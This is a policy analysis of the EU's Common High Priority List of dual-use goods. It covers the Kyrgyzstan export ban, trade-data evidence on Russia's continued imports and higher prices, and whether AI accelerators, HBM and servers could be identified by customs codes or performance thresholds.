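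The case against Kyrgyzstan rested on trade data for the first ten months of 2025. According to the Council, Kyrgyz imports of common high priority items from the EU were almost 800% higher than before the war, and Kyrgyz exports of such items to Russia were 1,200% higher. The Council gives no amounts, so these increases may be from a very small base. The figures also cover listed goods as a group, while the ban applies to only two codes. Still, it is hard to find an innocent explanation for such a rise in both imports from the EU and exports to Russia. The EU had also raised the matter with the Kyrgyz authorities many times, and it concluded that they had neither adopted nor enforced sufficient measures.

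*Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, the official announcement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the banned goods as "any computer numerical control machine and radios". The regulation's codes do not quite match this description. Code 8457.10 covers machining centres for metal, while computer-controlled lathes and milling machines have their own codes, which are also on the List. Code 8517.62 covers much more than radios, including the switches and routers in ordinary data networks. The Council justified the choice on the grounds that machining centres are used to produce arms, and transmission equipment is used in field communications and drone telemetry. The Commission adds that the EU's exports of these two kinds of goods to Kyrgyzstan and their re-export to Russia stood out.

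The ban makes customs officers' work much simpler. They can refuse a machining centre bound for Bishkek on its code and destination alone, unless an exception applies, without investigating the buyer. The ban does not cover processors under 8542.31, so an officer checking a shipment of them to Bishkek still faces all the uncertainty of the Dubai order. A week after the ban was adopted, two campaign groups asked the EU to extend it to all key high-priority items, in Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026).

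Starting with two codes is reasonable because a narrow ban does less harm to lawful trade and the EU can threaten to widen it. The Commission denies that it has imposed sanctions on Kyrgyzstan. It says that it still counts on Kyrgyz cooperation, for which it offers guidance and technical help. A Kyrgyz phone company that can no longer buy European routers may still see the ban as a sanction. *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion* (Goedemans, 2026) suggests that the measure could become a blueprint if it succeeds. Trade data will be needed to tell whether less equipment reaches Russia as a result.

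### The burden on lawful trade

Most of the people who answer these questions are presumably honest. Because the List is so broad, which is Hayes's complaint, a company that sells chips for washing machines has to consider the same risks as one whose chips could guide a missile. Both kinds of chip fall under HS code 8542.31. Banks have a related complaint. Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* told the law firm's clients that the October 2024 guidance implied a significant expansion of their obligations, even though BIS had adopted no new regulations.

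Officials reply that nobody has to examine everything equally closely. The Commission says the effort depends on a company's nature, including its sector, turnover and exposure to risk, and on its size, including the staff and money it can spare for compliance. A proper risk assessment should let the company concentrate on the most sensitive cases. BIS likewise does not want its sample certificate to replace forms that already work, or expect banks to ask for extra names just to screen them.

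This reply addresses the cost to each company but not the breadth of the codes. The distributor still has to find the few suspicious processor orders among all the ordinary ones, and the code doesn't help with that. Proportionality also gives smugglers a good reason to buy from small companies, if those companies may do less checking. The Commission lets each national authority decide how much checking is enough, so a distributor in one member state may face stricter demands than a competitor in another.

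A chip distributor that is unsure whether it has done enough to avoid liability can protect itself by turning away every new firm in Dubai, including honest ones. Clearer protection for careful sellers would help. The April 2026 regulation provides it for tankers, which Russia buys to carry oil outside Western restrictions. An EU seller is not liable if the buyer breaks a promise not to pass the ship on to Russia, provided the seller obtained that promise, made proper checks and acted in good faith. The Commission's explanation of Article 12gb contains no equally clear assurance for chip sellers.

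## Has the list reduced supplies to Russia?

Russia's imports of the listed goods fell by almost half in the spring of 2022, when the bans took effect, and later recovered at least partly. The List came out more than a year after the bans, and no published study appears to have measured its separate effect. There is good evidence that the controls as a whole changed where Russia buys these goods and what it pays for them. How much Russia still gets is much less certain, because the two main kinds of trade data conflict.

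### Mirror statistics

Russia has published no product-level trade data since 2022, so researchers estimate its imports by adding up what other countries report exporting to it. This is a form of mirror statistics, a method that usually compares the exporter's figures with the importer's to find large gaps, which point to errors or hidden trade. Researchers can't make that comparison without Russian figures.

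A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Before the war, Russia buys $100 million of processors a month from Dutch distributors, and Dutch customs reports all of it. After the bans Russia still buys $100 million a month, but from new places:

- $60 million comes from China, which reports it correctly;
- $20 million comes from the UAE, which publishes no product-level data;
- $10 million leaves Hong Kong with papers that name Kyrgyzstan as the destination;
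- $10 million leaves China under the code for a different product.

The reported exports now add up to $60 million, so Russia's imports seem to have fallen by 40% although they have not fallen. Russian customs would record $90 million or $100 million, depending on whether the importer repeats the false code. Its figures would also be slightly higher because import values usually include freight and insurance. The false code also makes trade in the other product look $10 million larger than it is. An ordinary mirror comparison could still expose the Hong Kong shipments, because Hong Kong would report exports that Kyrgyzstan never reported receiving.

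Data on exports to Russia are incomplete. Risinger and colleagues note that the UAE, which supplied about 5% of Russia's imports of listed goods in 2023, reports no product-level trade data, and that Kazakhstan's latest figures were from February 2024. Governments under Western pressure also have a reason to hide their exports to Russia. When Risinger and colleagues compared reported exports with Russian customs records, they found more underreporting than shipping costs could explain, much of it apparently in the figures from China and Hong Kong.

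The main alternative is Russian customs records, which cover individual transactions and which researchers obtain through unofficial channels. Where they exist, they are probably more reliable, because an importer in Moscow has less reason to deceive Russian customs than a trader in Hong Kong has to conceal a Russian buyer. But they omit some of Russia's trade with its customs-union partners, such as Kazakhstan, and the records available to researchers for the years after 2023 have further gaps.

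### How much still arrives?

Two studies from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT) estimate Russia's imports from other countries' export data, known as mirror statistics. Simola (2023), in *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, added up the exports of 86 countries and found that Russia's imports of listed goods were about 40% lower in the first half of 2023 than in the first half of 2021. Korhonen and Simola (2024), in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, used 40 exporting countries and a much wider group of restricted machinery and electronics, and found that imports fell 27% between 2021 and 2023. The sanctioning countries' monthly exports of these goods to Russia fell from $2.4 billion to $0.3 billion, while the other countries' exports rose from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion.

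The KSE Institute has used both kinds of data. From Russian customs records, Bilousova and colleagues calculated that monthly imports under the 45 codes then on the List were 10% lower in January to October 2023 than before the invasion. Their total for those months, $8.77 billion, would imply a fall of about 16%. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to all 50 codes and all of 2023. It put imports at $12.5 billion, only 2% below the pre-invasion level, although its monthly figures suggest about 4%. Two years later, Risinger and colleagues used mirror statistics and found that imports had been down by more than half for an extended period.

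| Study | Data | Goods | Periods compared | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simola | Partners' exports | Listed goods, July 2023 version | First half of 2021 and of 2023 | About 40% |
| Korhonen and Simola | Partners' exports | 443 restricted technology products | 2021 and 2023 | 27% |
| Bilousova and colleagues | Russian customs | 45 codes | January 2021–February 2022 and January–October 2023 | 10% |
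| Hilgenstock and colleagues | Russian customs | 50 codes | January 2021–February 2022 and 2023 | 2% |
| Risinger and colleagues | Partners' exports | 50 codes | Before the invasion and an extended period since | More than half |

The smallest and largest falls in the table come from the same institute, and Hilgenstock worked on both studies. For 2023, the customs records are more reliable than mirror statistics. For later years, the KSE researchers rely on mirror statistics because the customs records available to them are no longer complete. It is unclear whether mirror statistics now miss more of the trade than they did in 2023.

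The disagreement seems to be worst for chips, the List's top priority. Simola notes that Russian customs data show far larger semiconductor imports than mirror statistics do. Hilgenstock and colleagues count $2.3 billion of Tier 1 goods in 2023, or about $190 million a month. In the mirror data, Russia's main supplier of these goods before the war, the Netherlands, sent only about $20 million a month. Risinger and colleagues conclude from the mirror data that Russia has had lasting trouble replacing its Western chip suppliers. They may be right, but their data are weakest for chips.

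The percentage change in imports also depends on the base period. Russia bought heavily in the last quarter of 2021, which raises the pre-invasion average. Bilousova and colleagues attribute those purchases to anticipation of export controls. Comparing only the first nine months of each year excludes them. Russia imported $9.0 billion of listed goods in those months of 2023, about 9% more than in the same months of 2021, according to monthly figures from Hilgenstock and colleagues.

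Russia may still have received fewer goods, because prices rose. If average prices had risen by a quarter, 9% more money would have bought about 13% fewer goods. Russia's arms industry was also expanding, so even stable imports could have left it short of parts.

The totals also hide large differences between products. Simola found that exports to Russia of instruments for air and space navigation had almost stopped, while the value of some other goods, including machines for making semiconductors, was two to four times higher than before the war. *Working Around Sanctions*, a brief by Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), reports that countries that had not joined the sanctions had fully made up for the lost exports in two-thirds of strategic products.

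### New routes

The different kinds of data agree much better about routes, and they clearly show that the bans stopped most direct trade from coalition countries. Hilgenstock and colleagues found that direct shipments from these countries fell from 50.9% of the value of Russia's imports of listed goods in 2021 to 5.7% in 2023. Mainland China's share rose from 27.2% to 56.3%, Hong Kong's from 14.4% to 19.3%, Türkiye's from 0.2% to 5.7% and the UAE's from 0.4% to 4.2%. According to EconPol's *Impacts of Sanctions on the Russian Economy* (2024), EU exports to Russia of listed and "economically critical" goods in November 2023 were worth 2% of their pre-war value.

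They were less successful at separating Russia from Western companies. Bilousova and colleagues traced the listed goods that Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023 through each stage of supply. Companies headquartered in coalition countries were responsible for at least 43.9% of these goods by value. But factories in those countries made 20.9%, sellers based there made the final sale for 9.7%, and 4.8% were shipped to Russia from coalition territory. A chip designed in California can be made in Malaysia and sold from Hong Kong without passing through Western customs.

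Simola found that exports of listed goods from Central Asia and the Caucasus to Russia were 17 times higher in the first half of 2023 than two years earlier, and that EU exports of these goods to the region had risen by 145%. But this rise in EU exports equalled only about 13% of the fall in direct EU exports to Russia. Even if every item had continued to Russia, the EU's deliveries would still have been 76% below their old level. This calculation covers only goods shipped from the EU, so it does not include European-branded chips from Asian factories.

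Network equipment is an exception. Risinger and colleagues found that coalition exports of wireless and navigation goods to Russia's customs-union partners had increased, and that code 8517.62, which covers network equipment, accounted for almost all of the increase. The main exporters were Sweden, the United States and Latvia. The EU's later ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan covers two codes, including this one.

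### Higher prices

Russia pays more than other buyers for many of these goods, but estimates of how much more vary widely. Simola compared Chinese export prices for 34 listed and other dual-use products between the first halves of 2021 and 2023. The median price rose by 78% for Russia and by 12% for other buyers. Turkish exporters raised their prices by a median of 80% for Russia and 19% for other buyers, across 82 products. These samples are small because few countries report quantities. The quantities are also often in kilograms, which is a poor measure for goods such as machine tools.

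The July 2026 edition of the KSE tracker, which covers the whole List, reports that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Yet Russia's premium over the world market price, counting all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war. The two figures are compatible because they use different benchmarks. Suppose China sells a connector to its other customers for $1 and to Russia for $4, while the average world price is $3. Russia then pays a premium of 300% over the price China charges others, but only 33% over the world price. Risinger and colleagues add that Russia pays its non-Chinese suppliers little or no premium in the two tiers with the most trade by value.

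The 300% figure does not isolate the cost of sanctions. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same goods or bought in small amounts. A six-digit code covers both cheap and expensive products, so the average price can rise just because the mix has changed. Risinger and colleagues make no causal claim, and they warn that the results depend heavily on how one treats extreme values and combines different products.

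A comparison of brands provides stronger evidence that restrictions raise prices. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues found that the unit values of goods with Western trademarks rose by up to 35 percentage points more than those of similar goods with neutral trademarks. The mark-ups were also higher for companies that declared a stricter stance on serving Russia. Growing Russian demand alone can't easily explain this pattern, since it should have raised the prices of both kinds of brand. When a company refuses to sell, Russian buyers apparently have to pay someone else to get around the refusal.

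Most of the general price rise came a year before the List existed. Emlinger and Lefebvre report that the price index for all Russian imports rose by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. CEPII (2025), the French institute that published their brief, attributes about 3% to transport and insurance, and says that suppliers raised their own prices by 9% on average.

### What can be credited to the List?

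The list cannot have caused the collapse of direct trade or the first shift to China, because both followed the bans of 2022. The nine priority codes appeared in May 2023 and the list of 38 in July, when Russia's imports had been back near their old level for months.

Russia's imports of the listed goods show no obvious break after the List was introduced. The monthly figures from Hilgenstock and colleagues, which apply all 50 codes throughout, total $6.25 billion for the first half of 2023 and $6.23 billion for the second. July was weak, at $818 million, but December was the strongest month of the year, at $1.38 billion. In each of the two previous years, imports had been higher at the end of the year, so the level totals for 2023 could conceal a modest reduction. The List probably did not have a large, immediate effect on the value of trade. It may still have worked slowly, as companies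 and banks built it into their procedures, but by then other measures had been introduced.

The most important measure was an American executive order of December 2023, which threatened foreign banks with sanctions if they handled transactions for Russia's military industry. A report by EconPol (2024) attributes a decline in Russian imports after the end of 2023 to payment difficulties, which recent American orders made worse. The report covers imports in general, but Risinger and colleagues describe a case involving the List's Tier 3.A. Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of these goods from India in an average month of 2023, $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. An American deputy treasury secretary had reportedly warned Indian banks about such business in July, and by September monthly purchases had fallen to $7 million.

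India's exports rose sharply after the goods were already on the List, so the List by itself did not deter these suppliers or their banks. The fall after the warning is too abrupt to be a normal change in demand, although Risinger and colleagues also mention Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade. Threats to banks don't always have such visible effects. The premium that Russia paid China did not rise immediately after the December order, as it might have if Chinese banks had suddenly become reluctant.

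The List probably made the threat of penalties against banks more effective, because banks can use it to identify risky customers. If so, the effects of the List and the threat can't be neatly separated. The List might do very little without penalties, and banks that faced penalties but had no list to guide them might avoid all trade with Russia's neighbours.

The effect of blacklisting companies is harder to assess. New intermediaries appear after governments sanction old ones, so a sharp fall in one company's trade may not mean a similar fall in the total. Governments also blacklist companies whose trade with Russia is already conspicuous, and some of that trade would have moved to other companies anyway.

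### Comparing listed and unlisted goods

Comparing listed goods with similar unlisted goods could separate the List's effect from that of the bans. The available figures are suggestive at best, and they contradict each other. In Simola's mirror data, supplies of listed goods fell by about 40% and those of other dual-use goods by about 30%. In the customs data of Bilousova and colleagues, supplies of listed goods fell by 10%, while those of a broader set of critical components fell by 29%. The two comparison groups contain different products, and the set used by Bilousova and colleagues includes many car parts and overlaps with the List.

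Simola's comparison ends in June 2023, before the first long version of the List came out, so that version can't have caused the ten-point difference. Someone who made the same comparison a year later and found the same gap might easily have credited the List.

Korhonen and Simola come closest to the method needed to test the list's effect. They use difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period so that influences common to both cancel out. Their data separate 33 high-priority products from 152 other dual-use goods. But their main estimate compares restricted with unrestricted products from March 2022 onwards, so it tests the effect of the bans rather than that of the list.

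*Trade sanctions* by Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) also studies the bans as a whole. It combines Russian customs data with company accounts, domestic railway shipments and government procurement contracts. A study of the List would benefit from the same combination, which could show whether parts became scarcer for arms makers or only for civilian firms.

No published study seems to have tested the effect of publishing the List. A convincing study would need to compare the listed codes with unlisted codes that the bans cover equally and whose imports had followed the same trend before May 2023. Unlisted types of bearing might serve as a comparison for the four types listed in September 2023. The study would also need monthly quantities as well as values, and the date each code was added to the List. Groups of codes were added on different dates, so an effect that appeared with each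 addition would be hard to dismiss as coincidence.

Even with good data, comparing imports of listed and unlisted goods would have serious problems. Officials chose the codes because Russian arms makers wanted those goods, so demand for them was probably growing faster than for the comparison goods. That would make the List look less effective than it is. Misdeclaration would make it look more effective. If smugglers responded to the List by declaring listed goods under unlisted codes, recorded imports of listed goods would fall and those of unlisted goods would rise, while Russia received the same parts. The Russian records available to researchers also become less complete only months after the List appeared.

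### Failure, or friction?

Foreign parts found recently in Russian missiles could be used to argue that the List has failed. On 25 August 2026, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions policy, showed reporters dozens of foreign parts from Iskander ballistic missiles and from 48N6 missiles fired by S-400 launchers. Defense News reports that investigators had traced the guidance and navigation parts to the United States, Japan, Germany, Taiwan, France, Britain and Switzerland. American parts were the most common. Ukrainian military officials estimate that Russia makes more than 100 ballistic and other high-speed missiles a month and that output is rising.

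The List was meant to keep parts like these from Russia. Some of them may have been in storage for years, but Russia is making more missiles that still depend on Western electronics, which suggests that it isn't severely short of those electronics.

The Russian investigative outlet The Insider found from customs data that about 10,000 Russian companies imported more than $22 billion of sanctioned goods in 2024. Sanctioned goods are a much wider class than those on the List, so this figure is not comparable with the $12.5 billion of listed goods imported in 2023. More than 2,000 of the companies were contractors for leading arms makers. They imported over $5 billion of sanctioned goods, some of them for civilian customers.

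The average importer accounted for about $2.2 million, which helps explain why removing one has so little effect. The Insider matched customs records with data on sales inside Russia and identified more than 300 importers with significant sales to arms makers. Together they imported about $2 billion, or roughly 9% of the total. The Insider suggests sanctioning all of them at once, before replacements can be set up, but this would still leave thousands of experienced importers that could replace them.

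The more favourable reading is that the controls raised costs and caused delays without stopping supply. There is decent evidence for higher costs, but delays are harder to document. Russia's imports did stay low for about five months in 2022 before recovering, and the loss of Indian suppliers in 2024 must have made buyers look for new ones. Russia may also get worse goods for its money. EconPol's analysis of prices and quantities found a shift towards lower-quality suppliers in countries such as China, Türkiye and Kazakhstan.

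Both the routes and the prices changed, which suggests that the controls as a whole had some effect. There is little evidence that the List itself did. If close attention to the top tiers had made those goods especially hard to get, Russia would probably have paid the highest premiums for them. Risinger and colleagues found instead that the premium Russia paid to China was smallest in Tiers 1 and 2. However, many Western chips reach Russia through Hong Kong, and the premium paid to China may not reflect their prices.

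Higher prices are also a weak obstacle when the part is cheap. If the price of a $20 chip rises to $80, a missile that needs it costs hardly any more than before. Quadrupling the price matters far more for a computer-controlled machine tool. In 2025 Russia was paying China a premium of nearly 300% for these machines and their parts, yet they make up the only tier in which its imports have grown since the controls began.

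## Which AI hardware could a list name, and could customs recognise it?

An AI accelerator can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and developers use thousands of them to train a leading model. Only a few companies make accelerators, and anyone who wants to divert enough of them to make a difference has to move a lot of expensive hardware. This makes accelerators better candidates for a priority list than the $20 chips in a missile. But the List names goods by six-digit customs code, and no six-digit code separates an accelerator from the processor in a laptop.

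### Ranking the hardware

The List reserves its top tier for critical goods that Russia does not make and few companies supply. The condition about home production depends on which country is the target, and an AI agreement may not have a single target. Most countries make no advanced chips, so almost all the hardware considered here would meet that condition for them. China is a more informative test case because it makes some of this hardware and is trying to make the rest. No government or researcher seems to have published such a ranking, so the tiers below only illustrate how the test might work.

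Among the components of an AI computer, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the clearest candidate for a list. Accelerators depend on it, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for China's production of advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend accelerators. China was also reportedly pressing for looser controls on HBM, which suggests that Chinese factories could not meet the demand. That was the position in September 2025, but it may change, because ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads the Chinese effort to make HBM, could still buy American chip-making equipment at the time.

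Accelerators fail a strict version of the test, because Huawei makes the Ascend. They better fit the wording of Tier 2, which covers goods that a country may be able to make but prefers to buy abroad. Whether China prefers foreign accelerators is debatable. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese government raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20 after Washington approved its sale to China, and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Yet China's antitrust terms from 2020 oblige Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs.

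An AI list should probably give more weight to how critical an item is than to who can make it. The Common High Priority List considers whether Russia can make an item itself, which suits a country that imports what it cannot make. A party to an AI agreement, however, could exceed the agreement's limits with imported accelerators, domestic ones or both. It would also make little sense to rank memory above the chips that use it, since the chips do the computing that an agreement would limit.

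Many companies assemble AI servers, so servers also fail the test. They still belong in the same tier as the accelerators inside them, because otherwise a smuggler could lower a shipment's priority by leaving the accelerators in the servers. The case for listing high-speed switches is weaker. A large cluster can't train a model efficiently without them, but several companies make them, including Huawei, and a small cluster can run on ordinary network equipment.

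The most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, pass the test better than anything else. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. But the Common High Priority List puts chip-making equipment in its fourth tier, and an AI list might reasonably do the same, because a new machine takes years to add to the world's stock of accelerators and customs officers are unlikely to overlook a machine the size of a bus. Less advanced tools are harder to control. China has its own toolmakers, such as AMEC, and some tools can make both old and advanced chips, so the machine alone does not show what the buyer will produce.

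| Illustrative tier | Hardware | Critical? | Does China make it? | Few makers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerators, loose or on boards | Yes | Yes, but HBM limits output | Yes, for the most advanced |
| 1 | HBM | Yes | In development, as of 2025 | Yes |
| 1 | Servers and racks with Tier 1 accelerators | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | High-speed switches and links | For large clusters | Yes | Fairly |
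| 3 | Chip-making equipment | For future supply | In part | Varies from one maker to many |

### Which codes the goods travel under

American customs rulings provide the best public evidence of how officials classify this hardware. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) concerns the GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. A Taiwanese manufacturer's American subsidiary planned to import the rack from Mexico, where workers would install trays from Taiwan and add the cooling, power and network equipment. The agency agreed with the importer that the rack belongs under 8471.50.0150, a ten-digit American code within 8471.50, the subheading for processing units.

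Two weeks later, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026) put gaming PCs from Canada, which are much less powerful, under the same ten-digit code. The agency had also used the code for a data processing server from Poland (2026). An officer who reads 8471.50.0150 on a form therefore can't tell whether the box contains a gaming PC or 72 of the most powerful chips on the market.

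The code also makes it harder to count accelerators from trade data. The trays fall under 8471.50 when they enter Mexico, and so does the finished rack when it enters the United States, so the same 72 GPUs appear twice in the statistics. The agency treats the rack as Taiwanese because the trays do the essential work, so the declared country of origin can help reveal the double count.

Accelerators shipped on their own boards have a different code. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) placed an AI accelerator from the American company SambaNova under 8473.30, parts and accessories for computers. The agency used the same full code, 8473.30.5100, in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025). Here too, the extra four digits do not distinguish AI equipment from consumer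 electronics.

A single customs code also covers different kinds of networking gear. In May 2019 the agency classified an InfiniBand switch, a type used to join servers into a supercomputer, under code 8517.62.0020 in *The tariff classification of a network switching device from China* (2019). The switch had 648 ports and could carry 130 terabits per second. Six days later the agency used the same code for an Ethernet switch in *The tariff classification of an automatic network transfer switch from China* (2019).

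The codes for loose chips are fairly clear from their descriptions. In the version that BIS prints, 8542.31 covers processors "whether or not combined with memories", which fits an accelerator with HBM mounted beside it. HBM shipped alone most likely falls under 8542.32, memories, although no published ruling seems to confirm this. HBM is normally shipped alone only from the memory factory to a plant that packages it with a processor, so a customs officer has good reason to ask questions about HBM addressed to anyone else, even though the code is broad.

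| HS code | AI hardware likely to use it | Place on the List | Ordinary goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Accelerator chips | Tier 1 | Laptop processors |
| 8542.32 | HBM shipped alone | Tier 1 | Phone memory |
| 8517.62 | High-speed switches | Tier 2 | Home routers |
| 8471.50 | AI servers and racks | Tier 3.A | Gaming PCs |
| 8471.80 | Some accelerator units | Tier 4.A | Other computer units |
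| 8486.20 | Chip-making machines | Tier 4.A | Machines for simple chips |
| 8473.30 | Accelerator boards | Not listed | Parts for any computer |

All but one of these codes are already on the Common High Priority List, so a new list that copied its method would add only 8473.30 to the codes that exporters and banks already know. The codes also match control classifications poorly. BIS cites 3A090 for chips but omits 4A090 for computers, even though AI servers are shipped under one of the List's codes.

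The single addition of 8473.30 would fill a real gap in the List. Whether that code covers GPU boards has also been disputed for years. *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (Wang, 2026) concerned Nvidia boards that a cryptocurrency miner imported in the autumn of 2021. Each carried a GPU from the same family as Nvidia's A100 accelerator. Customs accepted 8473.30 when the boards arrived and kept it when the importer protested the duty, but in court the government argued for 8543.90, parts of other electrical machines. Judge Wang chose 8473.30 in January 2026, more than four years after the first shipment. Neither code is among the 50 on the List, so an exporter who checked these boards against the List would have found no match under either classification.

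### Thresholds instead of codes

Export controls avoid the problem by describing what a chip can do. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the original criteria in 3A090 with two simpler paragraphs, which depend mainly on total processing performance (TPP). The January 2026 proclamation of an American tariff on AI chips, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), sets out the formula:

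$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

AI models consist largely of one repeated operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second a chip can theoretically do this. The formula doubles this figure because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Many chips work twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length largely cancels that advantage. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

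The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It stops a maker from avoiding the TPP limit by selling several small, efficient chips in place of one large chip. The two paragraphs in the 2023 version of 3A090 combine the measures as follows:

- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92;
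- 3A090.b covers less powerful chips, with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 escape both paragraphs if their maker did not design or market them for data centres.

Nvidia's H100 is easy to classify. Its fastest version performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. This is more than three times the limit in 3A090.a, so there is no need to consider its performance density, which would be about 19 given its area of 814 square millimetres.

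This calculation is easy to get wrong because Nvidia's advertised figure for the H100, about 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros. TPP does not include sparsity, so someone who missed the footnote would calculate about 31,700, twice the correct figure. The H100 is over the 4,800 line either way, but the same mistake would push a chip with a TPP of 2,500 over it.

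The thresholds also cover some consumer goods. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, performs about 330 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and has a TPP of about 5,300, so a priority list based on 3A090.a would include it. The overlap with consumer goods would still be far smaller than with 8542.31, and a list could use a higher threshold. A threshold of 10,000 TPP, for example, would include the H100 but exclude the RTX 4090.

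HBM has a simpler test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added it to the controls as 3A090.c. The test is memory bandwidth density, which is the speed at which the memory delivers data divided by the area of the package or stack. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7.4. Even the older HBM2 comes to about 2.8, at 256 gigabytes per second and 92 square millimetres. A typical GDDR6 chip, the fast memory on a graphics card, comes to about 0.4.

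With such a wide gap, a customs officer would rarely need to calculate anything. The officer would only need to establish that the part is HBM, which its part number should show. Accelerators have no comparable gap, because chips exist at nearly every level of performance and companies design new ones to fall just below the limit.

The Congressional Research Service describes how Nvidia repeatedly redesigned its chips for China to stay outside US export controls. After the controls of October 2022 covered the A100 and H100, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips. When the 2023 rules covered those as well, it announced the H20, a modified H100 with fewer cores. By Nvidia's figures, the H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which 3A090.b begins. The H20 also has fast memory, which is valuable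 for running finished models but which TPP doesn't count. In 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 even though its TPP was below the limit.

A threshold therefore has to be amended often. After the 2023 rewrite and the addition of HBM in December 2024, another rule in the Federal Register (2025) revised 3A090.a and added a note to it in January 2025. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the category. The category was thus amended four times in about 16 months, whereas the List's codes have not changed since February 2024. An international list would need several governments to agree on each amendment, or to give one body the power to make it.

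### What an officer can check

A customs officer can't measure TPP at an airport, but an officer who knows the model can look it up. The definition in the Federal Register uses the theoretical maximum, which it assumes to be the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. Makers also publish classifications. NVIDIA, for example, lists the control classification and HS code it applies to each product, though only for information and without any guarantee.

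Customs officers can find clues in the shipping papers, which give the value, weight and quantity, before they open the box. A GB300 rack costs millions of dollars and weighs more than a tonne, so a consignment of "computers" with such figures is clearly not gaming PCs. Loose accelerators have a very high value per kilogram. A smuggler can hide this by understating the value, but doing so adds a false declaration to the offence and gives customs a legal ground to stop the goods.

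If the shipping papers are vague, the officer can read the model and serial numbers on the label, but the label may be false. Smugglers have already used dummy servers to disguise American GPUs, and relabelling a card is easier. Someone with training can compare the board with the maker's photographs, or ask the maker whether the serial number matches the model. Few customs posts will have such a person on duty, so the list would be most useful if it told the officer whom to call.

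Performance density is much harder to verify because it depends on the area of the silicon, which isn't on the label or in a typical brochure, and which the officer can't see without taking the package apart. For chips near the limits of 3A090.b, an officer would need the maker's classification or an expert's opinion. This is a good reason for a priority list to use a single high TPP threshold and leave borderline chips to licensing officials.

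New software can change a product's performance after it has cleared customs. The mining boards in Wang's case did not run at the speed the importer expected until it had installed new firmware, which Nvidia supplied by download, on every board. The judgment does not give the speeds, so the firmware may not have changed the boards' TPP. Still, an officer who tested a suspicious card might measure only the speed its current firmware allows. For this reason too, the theoretical maximum is a better basis than measured speed, although it depends on an accurate brochure.

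Complex thresholds can reduce compliance. One company or association told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rules, and that others would either break them unknowingly or refuse lawful business to be safe. The bureau disagreed, but it simplified the calculations in 3A090. A year later it acknowledged that carefully targeted controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. Customs officers have less time to study complex controls than exporters' lawyers do.

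### Making customs codes more precise

Governments could try to combine the two systems, so that an ordinary customs form carries some technical information. The simplest way is to add digits to the customs code. The United States already has an export code for graphics processing units, 8542.31.00.40, according to Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*, a page on a trade-data website. This code is more precise than 8542.31, but it covers both a laptop's graphics chip and an H100. It may also miss accelerators that aren't GPUs, such as SambaNova's. Base uses the code to flag that an exporter may need a licence, but warns that this is only a heuristic.

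Codes longer than six digits also differ between countries. A product list from Dell (2019) gives several codes for a single laptop. All begin with 8471.30, but one continues with 0100, another with 12 and another with 10. Parties to an agreement could adopt the same extra digits for AI hardware, which would be simpler than changing the Harmonized System. But a country outside the agreement would have no reason to use them, so the information could be lost when a shipment passed through that country.

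A new six-digit code would solve this, because nearly every trading country would have to use it. But the World Customs Organization, which maintains the system, revises it only every five or six years, and the next edition is due to take effect in January 2028. Any AI category not already in that edition would probably have to wait until the 2030s, when a performance limit written today would be badly out of date. A code for "processors with stacked memory in the same package" might stay useful longer than one with a TPP figure, though it would not cover accelerators that use other memory.

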